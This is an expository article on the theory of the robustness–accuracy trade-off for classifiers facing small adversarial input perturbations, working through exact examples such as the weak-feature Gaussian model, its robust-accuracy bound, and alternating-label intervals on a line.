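# Data distributions in which robustness to small perturbations must cost accuracy

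## Standard error, robust error and what counts as a conflict

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, or +1 or −1 to a list of numbers. Classifiers trained by the usual methods can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly on purpose. For images, the alteration is often too small for a person to see. Some training methods make a classifier resist such alterations, but the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than one trained by the usual methods. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have studied whether this loss is a defect of the methods or unavoidable, using simple probability distributions for which they can calculate the answer exactly.

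### Two ways of counting mistakes

Take an input x to be a vector of d numbers and y to be its label. The data distribution is the probability law of the pairs (x, y): it fixes how often each input occurs and with which label. The input need not determine the label. The same x may carry +1 three times in four and −1 the fourth time. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that it gets an ordinary input wrong:

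standard error of f = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Standard accuracy is one minus the standard error. The Bayes classifier has the smallest standard error possible for the distribution, though this error may still be large if the labels are noisy.

An adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input before it reaches the classifier. The perturbation set contains every δ whose size is at most the perturbation radius ε in a chosen norm, here L-infinity or L2. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L-infinity adversary may move every coordinate by ε at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so for an L2 adversary ε limits the combined change across all coordinates. The difference is considerable in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each of them moves by 8/255 of the brightness range, the L-infinity size of the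 change is about 0.03 while its L2 size is about 1.74.

The robust error counts an input as lost if any allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer:

robust error of f = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Robust error here treats the original input's label as the correct label for the perturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues (2018) call this the "corrupted instance" definition in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

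The two errors are related by simple bookkeeping. Suppose f already misclassifies x. Doing nothing (δ = 0) is an allowed perturbation, so x counts towards the robust error as well. Suppose instead that f classifies x correctly. Then x counts towards the robust error only if some allowed perturbation carries it across the decision boundary, the border between the regions to which f gives different labels. No input falls under both cases, so the probabilities add:

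robust error = standard error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the probability that f classifies the input correctly and an allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES on this identity.

An example from *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows how standard error and boundary error add up to robust error. Inputs lie uniformly between −1 and 1. The label is +1 with probability 3/4 to the right of zero and 1/4 to the left. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at zero and is wrong a quarter of the time. With ε = 0.2, an adversary can flip its prediction on any input between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifth of all inputs. The classifier is right on three quarters of those, so the boundary error is 0.15 and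 the robust error is 0.40. Moving the boundary to 0.2 raises the standard error to 0.30 but lowers the boundary error to 0.10, because the new classifier is already wrong on more of the inputs near its boundary. The robust error is still 0.40.

A classifier that returns the same label for every input has no decision boundary and so no boundary error. Its robust error therefore equals its standard error, which is the combined frequency of all the other labels. When the perturbation radius ε is large, a constant classifier can have the lowest robust error of any classifier, as it does in Frank's example once ε exceeds 1/3.

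### Why the optimal robust classifier is harder to find

The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable label at each input x, regardless of the other inputs. This minimizes the standard error because that error is an average over inputs, and the prediction at x affects only x's contribution to the average.

This fails for robust error. The adversary can move any input within ε of x′ to x′, so the prediction at x′ affects the loss of all those inputs. As Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) explain in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, the risk at a single point depends on the whole ball around it, so the search has to consider the global pattern of predictions. They proved that a best pattern exists under general conditions, for perturbations bounded in any norm. This is not obvious, since there could have been only a sequence of ever better patterns.

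*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with three classes on a line. The classes are normally distributed with variance 1 and means −μ, 0 and μ. The outer classes each make up 35% of the data and the middle class 30%. At x = 0 the middle class is the most probable, so the Bayes classifier assigns it an interval around zero. A small perturbation can change the prediction for inputs near either end of that interval. In the case plotted in the paper, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a smaller robust error than the Bayes classifier, although it misclassifies every member of that class.

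With two classes on a line and a single boundary, a short calculation shows how the two problems differ. Let the classifier answer +1 above a threshold t and −1 below it, and write p₊ and p₋ for the density of each class multiplied by its frequency. The adversary can defeat the classifier on +1 inputs up to t + ε and on −1 inputs down to t − ε. If t moves up slightly, the +1 inputs near t + ε become vulnerable and the −1 inputs near t − ε become safe. At the best threshold these effects cancel:

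standard error: p₊(t) = p₋(t)

robust error: p₊(t + ε) = p₋(t − ε)

Frank derives these conditions for smooth densities. They are necessary but not sufficient, so one still has to compare the candidates with each other and with the constant classifiers. Under these conditions, the Bayes boundary lies where the two weighted densities are equal, while the robust boundary depends on their values at two points 2ε apart, neither of which is on that boundary. The midpoint between the densities solves both equations if they are mirror images, but the solutions usually differ if one density is higher or falls off faster than the other.

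### The definition of conflict

A distribution, together with a norm and a radius, has a conflict if no single classifier, of any form, attains both the smallest standard error and the smallest robust error. This definition is at the population level, meaning that it concerns the distribution itself, as if the number of training examples were unlimited. Dobriban and colleagues stress the same reading of their own results, in which more data, more computation or a richer family of models cannot remove a conflict where one exists.

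In terms of the identity above, a conflict exists when, for every Bayes classifier, some other classifier's boundary error is lower by more than its standard error is higher. We can also plot each classifier's standard error against its robust error. The Pareto frontier consists of the pairs at which neither error can fall without the other rising. It is a single point unless there is a conflict, in which case it contains at least two points, and the choice between them depends on how concerned one is about the adversary.

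The words "no single classifier" matter because a distribution can have several optimal robust classifiers with different standard errors. In Frank's example with ε = 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has the smallest possible robust error, 0.40, but the standard error rises from 0.25 at zero to 0.30 at either end. The threshold at zero minimizes both errors, so this distribution has no conflict at that radius. Someone who trained for robustness alone might get a threshold of 0.2 and wrongly conclude that robustness required the five-point loss in accuracy.

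Another of Frank's examples combines a real conflict with an avoidable loss. The label is −1 for inputs within 1/4 of zero, which have total probability 0.1, and +1 for the remaining inputs between −1 and 1. The Bayes classifier has no standard error, but its robust error at ε = 1/8 is 0.2. The smallest possible robust error is 0.1. A classifier that always answers +1 attains this minimum with a standard error of 0.1, while one that answers −1 only within 1/8 of zero attains it with a standard error of 0.05. (Frank puts the gap between these two standard errors near 1/5, but it cannot exceed 1/10, the probability of the whole −1 class, and the stated densities give 1/20.) The fair measure of the accuracy lost to robustness is therefore the smallest standard error among the optimal robust classifiers minus the Bayes error, a difference of five percentage points here.

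What counts as a conflict also depends on the convention about labels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala and colleagues (2018) defined an adversarial risk that does not count a perturbation against the classifier when it changes the true label. They proved that if a Bayes classifier supplies the reference labels, any classifier that minimises the standard risk plus a multiple of this adversarial risk is itself a Bayes classifier. Some conflicts therefore exist only because perturbations that change the true label are counted against the classifier.

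A high robust error is not by itself a sign of conflict. Take two equally frequent classes, each normal with variance 1 in every direction, centred at μ and −μ, and an L2 adversary with ε smaller than the length of μ. Dobriban and colleagues show that the Bayes classifier, which picks the nearer centre, is also an optimal robust classifier. The adversary's effect is the same as pulling each centre towards the other by ε:

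smallest standard error = Φ(−‖μ‖)

smallest robust error = Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and ε is 1.5, the standard error is 2.3% and the robust error 30.9%. Almost a third of inputs are open to attack, and nobody can do better. But a designer who wants robustness gives up no accuracy to get it. The classes are simply too close together for an adversary of that strength.

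### What prompted the constructions

The experiments behind all this came first. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some networks had ordinary training. Others had adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches at every step for the perturbation of each training image that hurts the network most, and the network then learns from the perturbed images. With ordinary training the standard accuracy was 92.20%. Against L-infinity changes the results were these:

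| Radius | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training raised the network's robust accuracy from zero to 41.93% but lowered its standard accuracy by more than twelve points. (Later networks have reached much higher robust accuracy.) Training on an equal mix of perturbed and unperturbed images brought standard accuracy back up to 84.72% but cut robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy, which was 99.36% with it and 99.31% without it.

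Figures like these cannot establish a conflict, because they describe particular networks trained on a limited number of images, and a shortage of examples can produce a similar drop. Tsipras and colleagues discuss an earlier result by Schmidt and others, in which learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. In that setting, a learner may have enough examples for accuracy but too few for robustness. With unlimited data, one classifier achieves both, so the two goals do not conflict.

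More recent theory separates the two effects. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how far the robust error of the best learning procedure must exceed the Bayes classifier's standard error, in the worst case over a broad class of smooth distributions. Up to constant factors, the excess is the sum of a term that shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows and a term that depends on the radius and remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Even the second term does not demonstrate a conflict, since it measures how much the adversary raises the lowest achievable error, and the adversary also raises it for the balanced normal classes above.

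Tsipras and colleagues had some evidence against the explanation that the gap comes from a shortage of data. When they varied the size of the training set, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as examples became plentiful. If scarcity alone caused the gap, one would expect it to close with more data, but it widened over the range they tested. This is suggestive, but the range was finite, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to calculate its Bayes classifier or its optimal robust classifier.

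So they constructed their own distribution, in which many individually weak features together identify the label, and proved a limit on robust accuracy there. The theorem covers any classifier, and its proof uses only the probabilities with which the classifier gives each answer. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe it more narrowly as a result about linear classifiers, which would leave open the possibility that more flexible models avoid the limit.

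## Many weak features that an adversary can reverse at once

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has one feature that predicts the label fairly well and a large number that barely predict it at all. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from N(ηy, 1)

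N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and η is a small positive number. The first coordinate is the strong feature and the other d are the weak features. The usual choice is p = 0.95, but any p from 0.5 to just under 1 gives qualitatively the same result.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

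### Why averaging works and how a small shift defeats it

The average of the weak features is much more useful. Its mean is still ηy, but the noise in the separate features largely cancels, which leaves a variance of 1/d. The probability that the average has the same sign as the label is therefore

accuracy of the average = Φ(η√d)

At η = 3/√d, as in the example, this accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%. That is almost five percentage points higher than the strong feature's accuracy, even though each feature in the average is barely better than chance on its own.

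The Bayes classifier uses everything. By Bayes' rule, it predicts the sign of

x₁ · log(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

With the numbers above, the classifier follows the weak features over the strong one whenever their average has the opposite sign to the strong feature and is larger than about 0.005 in magnitude, a sixth of the average's typical size. This classifier mislabels about 0.05% of unperturbed inputs.

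An L-infinity adversary with radius 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes each feature's distribution from N(ηy, 1) to N(−ηy, 1), which is its distribution in the other class. In the example, each weak feature moves by only 0.06, while its standard deviation is 1. The accuracy of the average drops to Φ(−3), or 0.13%, and the Bayes classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.6%. An adversary with a radius below 1 can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

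The weak features are therefore non-robust features, meaning that they predict the label but an allowed perturbation can cancel or reverse what they predict. Researchers still build test data on this pattern. For example, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data with a few high-amplitude features and a larger set of low-amplitude ones, which a perturbation erases more easily.

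Having many weak features is not enough to create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives a similar distribution with no such conflict. Each of n coordinates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary may move every coordinate by 1/2. The sign of the sum is a very accurate classifier when n is large, with an error of about 0.13% at n = 22,500. An adversary can easily flip its prediction, because the sum is typically about 0.02n in size and the adversary can move it by 0.5n. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed positive level, however large n is.

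A nonlinear classifier avoids the problem by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up. Rounding removes the perturbation, so the robust error equals the standard error. This works because the unperturbed coordinates take only two values, and a perturbation of half a unit is too small to bring a coordinate closer to the other value. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a shifted weak feature is an ordinary value from the other class, so rounding cannot recover the original value.

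Nakkiran also shows that simple linear classifiers trade accuracy for robustness on his distribution. If the weights are all 0 or 1, including more coordinates lowers the standard error and raises the robust error. Someone who tried only such classifiers would conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict on this distribution. Nakkiran suggests that something similar may happen with image classifiers, where the trade-off could come from the classifiers' structure rather than the task. Ruling out this explanation for the Gaussian weak features requires a proof that covers every classifier.

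### The bound on robust accuracy

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues is such a result. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an L-infinity adversary with radius 2η or more is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

(In this theorem δ is an allowance for standard error. It has nothing to do with the perturbation δ of the previous section.)

The proof uses only the adversary that subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the strong feature unchanged. This perturbation does not depend on the classifier, and robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under it.

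Let G₊ be the distribution of the weak features when y = +1, and G₋ their distribution when y = −1. The shift turns G₊ into G₋ and the reverse. For any classifier, define four probabilities of answering +1:

- q₊₊, when x₁ = +1 and the weak features follow G₊
- q₊₋, when x₁ = +1 and the weak features follow G₋
- q₋₊, when x₁ = −1 and the weak features follow G₊
- q₋₋, when x₁ = −1 and the weak features follow G₋

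These four numbers determine the classifier's accuracy both with and without the shift:

| Label and strong feature | How often | Correct without the shift | Correct with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1, x₁ = +1 | p/2 | q₊₊ | q₊₋ |
| y = +1, x₁ = −1 | (1 − p)/2 | q₋₊ | q₋₋ |
| y = −1, x₁ = −1 | p/2 | 1 − q₋₋ | 1 − q₋₊ |
| y = −1, x₁ = +1 | (1 − p)/2 | 1 − q₊₋ | 1 − q₊₊ |

Next, combine them into two error rates:

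A = ½(1 − q₊₊ + q₋₋)

B = ½(1 − q₋₊ + q₊₋)

A is the error rate on unperturbed inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and B is the error rate on unperturbed inputs whose strong feature contradicts it. Adding up the columns of the table gives

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under the shift = (1 − p)A + pB

The second line has the same two error rates with their weights swapped. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks just like an unperturbed input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must mislabel the unperturbed one.

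It remains to compare the two lines term by term. For B, the weight p is exactly p/(1 − p) times the weight 1 − p. For A, the weight 1 − p is at most p/(1 − p) times the weight p, because (1 − p)² ≤ p² whenever p is at least one half. So

accuracy under the shift ≤ p/(1 − p) · standard error ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

which is the theorem. Nothing in the argument requires the classifier to be linear.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. To see where the 19 comes from, suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. Without an adversary, the weak features are almost certainly right, and the input is one of the one in twenty whose strong feature is wrong. With the adversary, the same combination also arises from the nineteen in twenty inputs whose strong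 feature is right. A classifier that trusts the weak features when it sees this combination therefore classifies the one in twenty correctly without an adversary, but misclassifies the nineteen in twenty with one.

The same method applies to other adversaries that can disguise one class as the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses a similar model with an L-infinity radius of 2η = 4/√d and adds a second adversary that rotates or translates the input. For suitable settings, one classifier has a robust error below 10% against the L-infinity adversary, and a different one does against the spatial adversary, but no single classifier has an average robust error much below 42.5% across the two. The first classifier relies on the strong feature and the second on weak features that the spatial adversary cannot alter, so robustness to one adversary conflicts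 with robustness to the other.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Tsipras and colleagues call the theorem tight because one classifier meets its bound exactly. When δ = 1 − p, the bound on robust accuracy is p. The classifier that returns the sign of the strong feature has both standard and robust accuracy p for any radius from 2η up to 1.

By the theorem, a classifier with standard accuracy of p or more has robust accuracy of at most p. One with standard accuracy below p also has robust accuracy below p, since robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy. The smallest possible robust error is therefore 1 − p, or 5% in the example. Any classifier with standard accuracy strictly above p has robust accuracy strictly below p, so every optimal robust classifier has a standard accuracy of exactly p, or 95%. The Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.95%, which is 4.95 percentage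 points higher than that of any optimal robust classifier.

The bound is also nearly exact between these extremes when the average of the weak features is reliable. A classifier that answers +1 if either the strong feature or the weak average is positive has a standard accuracy of about 97.5%, because it fails on inputs labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong, which are 2.5% of the total. Under attack, it misclassifies essentially all inputs labelled −1 but still classifies 95% of those labelled +1 correctly, so its overall accuracy falls to 47.5%. The bound is 19 × 2.5%, also 47.5%.

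So the Pareto frontier is close to a straight line from about 100% standard and 0% robust accuracy to 95% on both. Giving up five points of standard accuracy is a modest loss for the robustness gained, but a classifier that keeps nearly all of them has almost no robustness.

### What ordinary and adversarial training find

Theorem 2.1 leaves open which of these classifiers a training method would choose. Theorem 2.2 answers this for the soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers. It predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights, and chooses w to minimise

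average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) + ½λ‖w‖²

The first term, the hinge loss, penalises inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second discourages large weights. The theorem averages the hinge loss over the whole distribution, so its result does not depend on a shortage of data. It also assumes that λ is tuned so that w has length 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at radius 2η. Adversarial training instead gives standard and robust accuracy both equal to p, for any radius below 1.

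The proof for ordinary training begins with symmetry. If two weak features had different weights, exchanging the weights would leave the loss unchanged, because the features have the same distribution. Averaging the original and exchanged weights would not increase the hinge loss, which is convex, and would make w shorter. All weak features must therefore have the same weight, and we can replace them by one combined feature

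z = (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/√d

At η = 4/√d this follows N(4y, 1). The classifier is now the sign of w₁x₁ + vz, with w₁² + v² = 1.

The next step shows that v is at least 1/√2, so that z counts for at least as much as the strong feature. If v were smaller, then z could not reliably make up for the strong feature when that feature is wrong. Those inputs alone would contribute more than 0.016(1 − p) to the hinge loss. A classifier that ignores the strong feature has a total hinge loss below 0.0004. At p = 0.975 the first figure is also 0.0004, and at any smaller p it is larger, so a small v cannot be optimal. (This is where the limit of 0.975 comes from. It is a convenience of the proof.)

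With probability Φ(3), yz exceeds 1, and whenever it does, vz outweighs the strong feature and the answer is correct. After a shift of 2η, z follows N(−4y, 1), and by the same calculation the answer is wrong more than 99% of the time.

For adversarial training, the worst perturbation of a linear classifier moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts most. The hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)

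where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with positive weight wᵢ contributes wᵢ(ε − yxᵢ) to the expression, a normal variable with mean wᵢ(ε − η). At ε = 2η this mean is positive, so the feature raises the loss on average. Its noise also raises the loss, again because of convexity. Setting wᵢ to zero removes both and shortens w, and only the strong feature remains. (The published proof gives the mean as 2η − ε, apparently a slip, but the conclusion holds.)

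By this calculation, adversarial training of this linear classifier stops using the weak features once the radius reaches η. Tsipras and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb: a feature helps a robust linear classifier roughly when its correlation with the label is at least ε. They found much the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits.

Theorem 2.2 also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation designed against one classifier also fools another. Two SVMs trained on separate samples from this distribution would both rely on the weak features, so shifting those features towards −y would fool both.

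*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows the same two problems in a quite different learner, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. These networks receive labelled examples as part of their input and use them to classify a new case. With ordinary training, they cannot reach optimal robustness, even with unlimited training tasks and examples. Adversarial training can lower their standard accuracy, and unlimited data does not prevent this either.

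### Changes that shrink or remove the conflict

The conflict disappears at p = 1 because the strong feature then always matches the label, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 100% standard and robust accuracy at every radius below 1. When p is just below 1, giving up a little standard accuracy can allow much higher robust accuracy. At p = 0.99, robustness requires giving up at most one percentage point of standard accuracy, but a classifier with 99.9% standard accuracy can have at most 9.9% robust accuracy.

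This case matters for photographs, because many researchers assume that people classify them both accurately and robustly. If so, robust features that determine the label exist, as at p = 1. In the conference version of their paper, Tsipras and colleagues replied that no concrete evidence supported the assumption. In a later version they were more cautious, and added that networks might rely on non-robust features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. That may well be true, but the loss of accuracy would then be a fault of the networks, since such a distribution has no conflict between accuracy and robustness. They also changed the abstract to say that the tension "may exist" rather than "exists", but left the theorems the same.

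Making the weak features weaker also reduces the conflict between accuracy and robustness. At η = 1/√d their average is right only 84% of the time, and the Bayes classifier's accuracy is about 96%, one point more than the strong feature alone. Without weak features, the best standard and robust accuracies are both 95%. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a similar analysis of its own models, where the trade-off is entirely due to the non-robust features and would vanish without them. Removing the weak features is a poor remedy here, though, because it doesn't raise the best robust accuracy and it lowers the best accuracy available when there is no adversary.

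*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) instead restricts the adversary, who may not change the first k coordinates. The bound has the same form, with p replaced by a larger p′. If η = 3/√d and the protected coordinates are the strong feature and a quarter of the weak ones, the best classifier that uses only those features is right about 97.9% of the time. The accuracy lost to robustness then falls from about five percentage points to about two.

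The choice of norm matters even more. An L2 adversary with a radius of 0.06 has to spread its perturbation across 10,000 weak features, so it can lower the accuracy of their average only from 99.87% to 99.84%. It would need a radius of 6 to shift every weak feature by 2η. The average is more robust than the strong feature to L2 perturbations, because an adversary with a radius just above 1 can reverse the sign of the strong feature, while the average still has a robust accuracy of nearly 98%.

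### How large the radius has to be

The theorem requires a radius of at least 2η, but an adversary with radius η can already subtract ηy from each weak feature and leave it with mean zero in both classes. The weak features then carry no information about the label, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p. The following calculation shows that the conflict between robustness and accuracy need not begin at this radius.

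Let η be 10/√d, so that the average of the weak features has mean ηy and a standard deviation of η/10. With d = 10,000, η is 0.1. Consider a classifier with a fallback rule:

- if the weak average is larger than η/2 in absolute value, answer with its sign
- otherwise, answer with the sign of the strong feature

Without an adversary, the average is near η or −η, and it would have to stray five standard deviations to trigger the fallback. That happens about three times in ten million, so the standard accuracy is almost exactly 100%.

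An adversary with radius η can move the average from near ηy to near zero. The rule would follow the average to the wrong answer only if it landed beyond η/2 on the other side of zero, which again requires a deviation of five standard deviations. On nearly every input, the adversary can therefore do no more than trigger the fallback to the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. The robust accuracy is about 95%, the highest any classifier can have at this radius.

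One classifier thus comes within one millionth of both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, so for practical purposes the two do not conflict at radius η. They still conflict by the strict definition, because only a classifier that always follows the strong feature reaches a robust accuracy of exactly 95%, and its standard accuracy is also 95%, about five points below the best.

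The fallback rule depends on telling two situations apart. An attacked average from the class +1 is near η − ε, and an unperturbed average from the class −1 is near −η. They are 2η − ε apart, and the distance shrinks to nothing at ε = 2η. With the fallback threshold set to half the radius, the results for η = 10/√d and p = 0.95 are these:

| Radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
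| η | 100.00% | 95.0% |
| 1.5η | 99.97% | 94.4% |
| 1.8η | 99.2% | 79.9% |
| 2η | 97.5% | 47.5% |

The rule still loses almost no accuracy at a radius of 1.5η, but at 2η it reaches the limit set by Theorem 2.1. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present the model with a radius of 20/√d, which equals 2η here. Halving that radius would nearly eliminate the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

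How close the radius must be to 2η depends on how large the average is relative to its noise. At η = 3/√d, the two situations are three standard deviations apart when the radius is η, and the same rule has a standard accuracy of 99.7% and a robust accuracy of 89.0%. This robust accuracy is clearly below 95%, but far above the maximum of about 6% that Theorem 2.1 would allow at radius 2η for the same standard accuracy.

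The SVM does worse than the fallback rule at radii between η and 2η. Adversarial training makes it discard the weak features, which leaves it with 95% standard and robust accuracy. At η = 10/√d and a radius of 1.5η, it loses almost five points of standard accuracy to gain about half a point of robust accuracy. As in Nakkiran's example, most of that loss comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, which cannot use the average of the weak features when it is large and ignore it when it is small.

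In Nakkiran's second construction, a classifier with no standard error and no robust error exists, but it would take too long to run. One coordinate gives the label directly, with a signal so weak that a small perturbation erases it. The remaining coordinates contain a robust encoding of the label that takes exponentially long to decode. The distribution itself therefore does not force a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

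### Whether the shifted inputs still deserve their original label

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the 2η shift itself. It counts a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one there. Its example, from a version of the model with a single weak feature, is an input with label +1 whose strong feature is wrong (x₁ = −1) and whose weak feature is η. When the adversary changes the weak feature to −η, both features point to −1. That is the more probable label for the perturbed input, so a classifier that answers −1 is making the best possible inference. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "questionable" under this definition.

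That example starts from an input whose strong feature was already misleading, which is a minority case, but the objection applies more broadly. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the shift makes the opposite label more probable on about 99.4% of inputs, because the Bayes classifier always gives the more probable label and its accuracy under the shift is 0.6%. If shifts that change the more probable label do not count against a classifier, the Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy, in line with the result of Suggala and colleagues described earlier.

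The objection includes the caveat that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. Which definition is appropriate depends on what the label records. If it records a fact settled before the adversary acted, such as whether a spammer wrote a message, the original label remains correct however misleading the evidence becomes, and Theorem 2.1 describes a real trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the label records only what an ideal observer would conclude from the perturbed input, the adversary has changed the correct answer, and a classifier that changes its prediction has made no mistake.

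## Labels that alternate within the adversary's reach

In the weak-feature model, the adversary needs thousands of noisy coordinates to disguise one class as the other. Zhang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced TRADES, gave an example with one coordinate and no label noise in which robustness still conflicts with accuracy. The input x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Intervals of width ε, the perturbation radius, divide this range and are labeled −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. If 1/ε is an even number, each label covers half the range. In one dimension, the L-infinity and L2 norms are the same, since both equal the distance moved.

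The Bayes classifier answers with the label of the interval that contains x, and it is never wrong. But a move of ε or less takes any input into an interval with the other label, so an adversary can defeat this classifier everywhere. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a classifier that always answers +1:

| | Bayes classifier | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
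| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

### Pairing inputs with opposite labels

The paper's table lists 1/2 as the optimal robust error. Each input x in a −1 interval can be paired with x + ε, which sits at the same place in the next interval and has the label +1. The point halfway between them, x + ε/2, is within the adversary's reach from both. If the classifier outputs +1 there, the adversary can cause an error on x, and if it outputs −1, the adversary can cause an error on x + ε. So for any classifier, the adversary can cause an error on at least one member of each pair. Every input belongs to exactly one pair and both members are equally likely, so the robust error is at least 1/2.

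The same pairs show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A classifier with the optimal robust error of 1/2 must be safe on one member of almost every pair, meaning that it gives that member's correct label to every point within ε of it. The other member is exactly ε away, so it receives the same label, which is wrong for it. Every optimal robust classifier is therefore wrong on half of the unperturbed inputs.

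### Wider intervals

The example defines the labels in terms of the adversary's radius, which makes it hard to see how much the conflict depends on the ratio of interval width to radius. Let w be the width of each interval and r the adversary's radius. The calculation below ignores the two ends of the line, which matter little when there are many intervals.

The adversary can make the Bayes classifier misclassify every input within r of a border. Each interval of width w has two borders, so the classifier's robust error is 2r/w for r up to w/2, where it reaches 1.

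For the lower bound, take the strip of width 2r just to the left of a border and shift it to the right by 2r. It lands on the strip of width 2r on the other side, where the label is different. The two inputs in each pair are 2r apart, so both can reach the point halfway between them. Every interval has one such strip at each end, and the strips do not overlap as long as 4r is at most w. They then contain a fraction 4r/w of all inputs, and any classifier loses at least half of these:

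robust error ≥ 2r/w, when r ≤ w/4

This bound equals the robust error of the Bayes classifier, so robustness and accuracy do not conflict up to r = w/4. At that radius the strips fill the intervals and the bound reaches 1/2. A stronger adversary can still use the same pairs, so the bound stays at 1/2. The constant classifier attains it, while the robust error of the Bayes classifier keeps rising.

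Take r = 0.3w. Only the middle 40% of each interval is more than r from a border, so the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 60%, against 50% for the constant classifier. But the constant classifier loses more accuracy than necessary. A classifier that answers −1 in the middle 40% of each −1 interval and +1 everywhere else also has a robust error of 50%, but its standard error is 30% instead of 50%. An adversary can't move any +1 input into those middle stretches, so every +1 input is still safe. No −1 input is safe, because the stretches are only 0.4w wide and the adversary can move an input anywhere within a window 0.6w wide.

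Frank calls a set like these middle stretches degenerate, meaning that the classifier's predictions there don't affect its robust error. Frank also proves that on a line, when the inputs have a density, any optimal robust classifier is equivalent in this sense to one whose regions are all wider than twice the radius. Removing the narrow regions here gives the constant classifier, which is less accurate than the classifier that keeps them.

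No classifier with a robust error of 50% has a standard error below 30% here. If a classifier is robustly correct on inputs on both sides of a border, those inputs must be separated by a gap of 2r in which it is not robustly correct. When r exceeds w/4, this gap is more than half an interval, so a classifier that protects inputs of both labels this way protects fewer than half of all inputs. A classifier with the lowest possible robust error must therefore protect one label completely. It can classify the other label correctly only at points more than r from a border, so its standard error is at least r/w.

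| Radius | Robust error of the Bayes classifier | Smallest robust error | Smallest standard error at that robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1w | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25w | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3w | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.4w | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5w or more | 100% | 50% | 50% |

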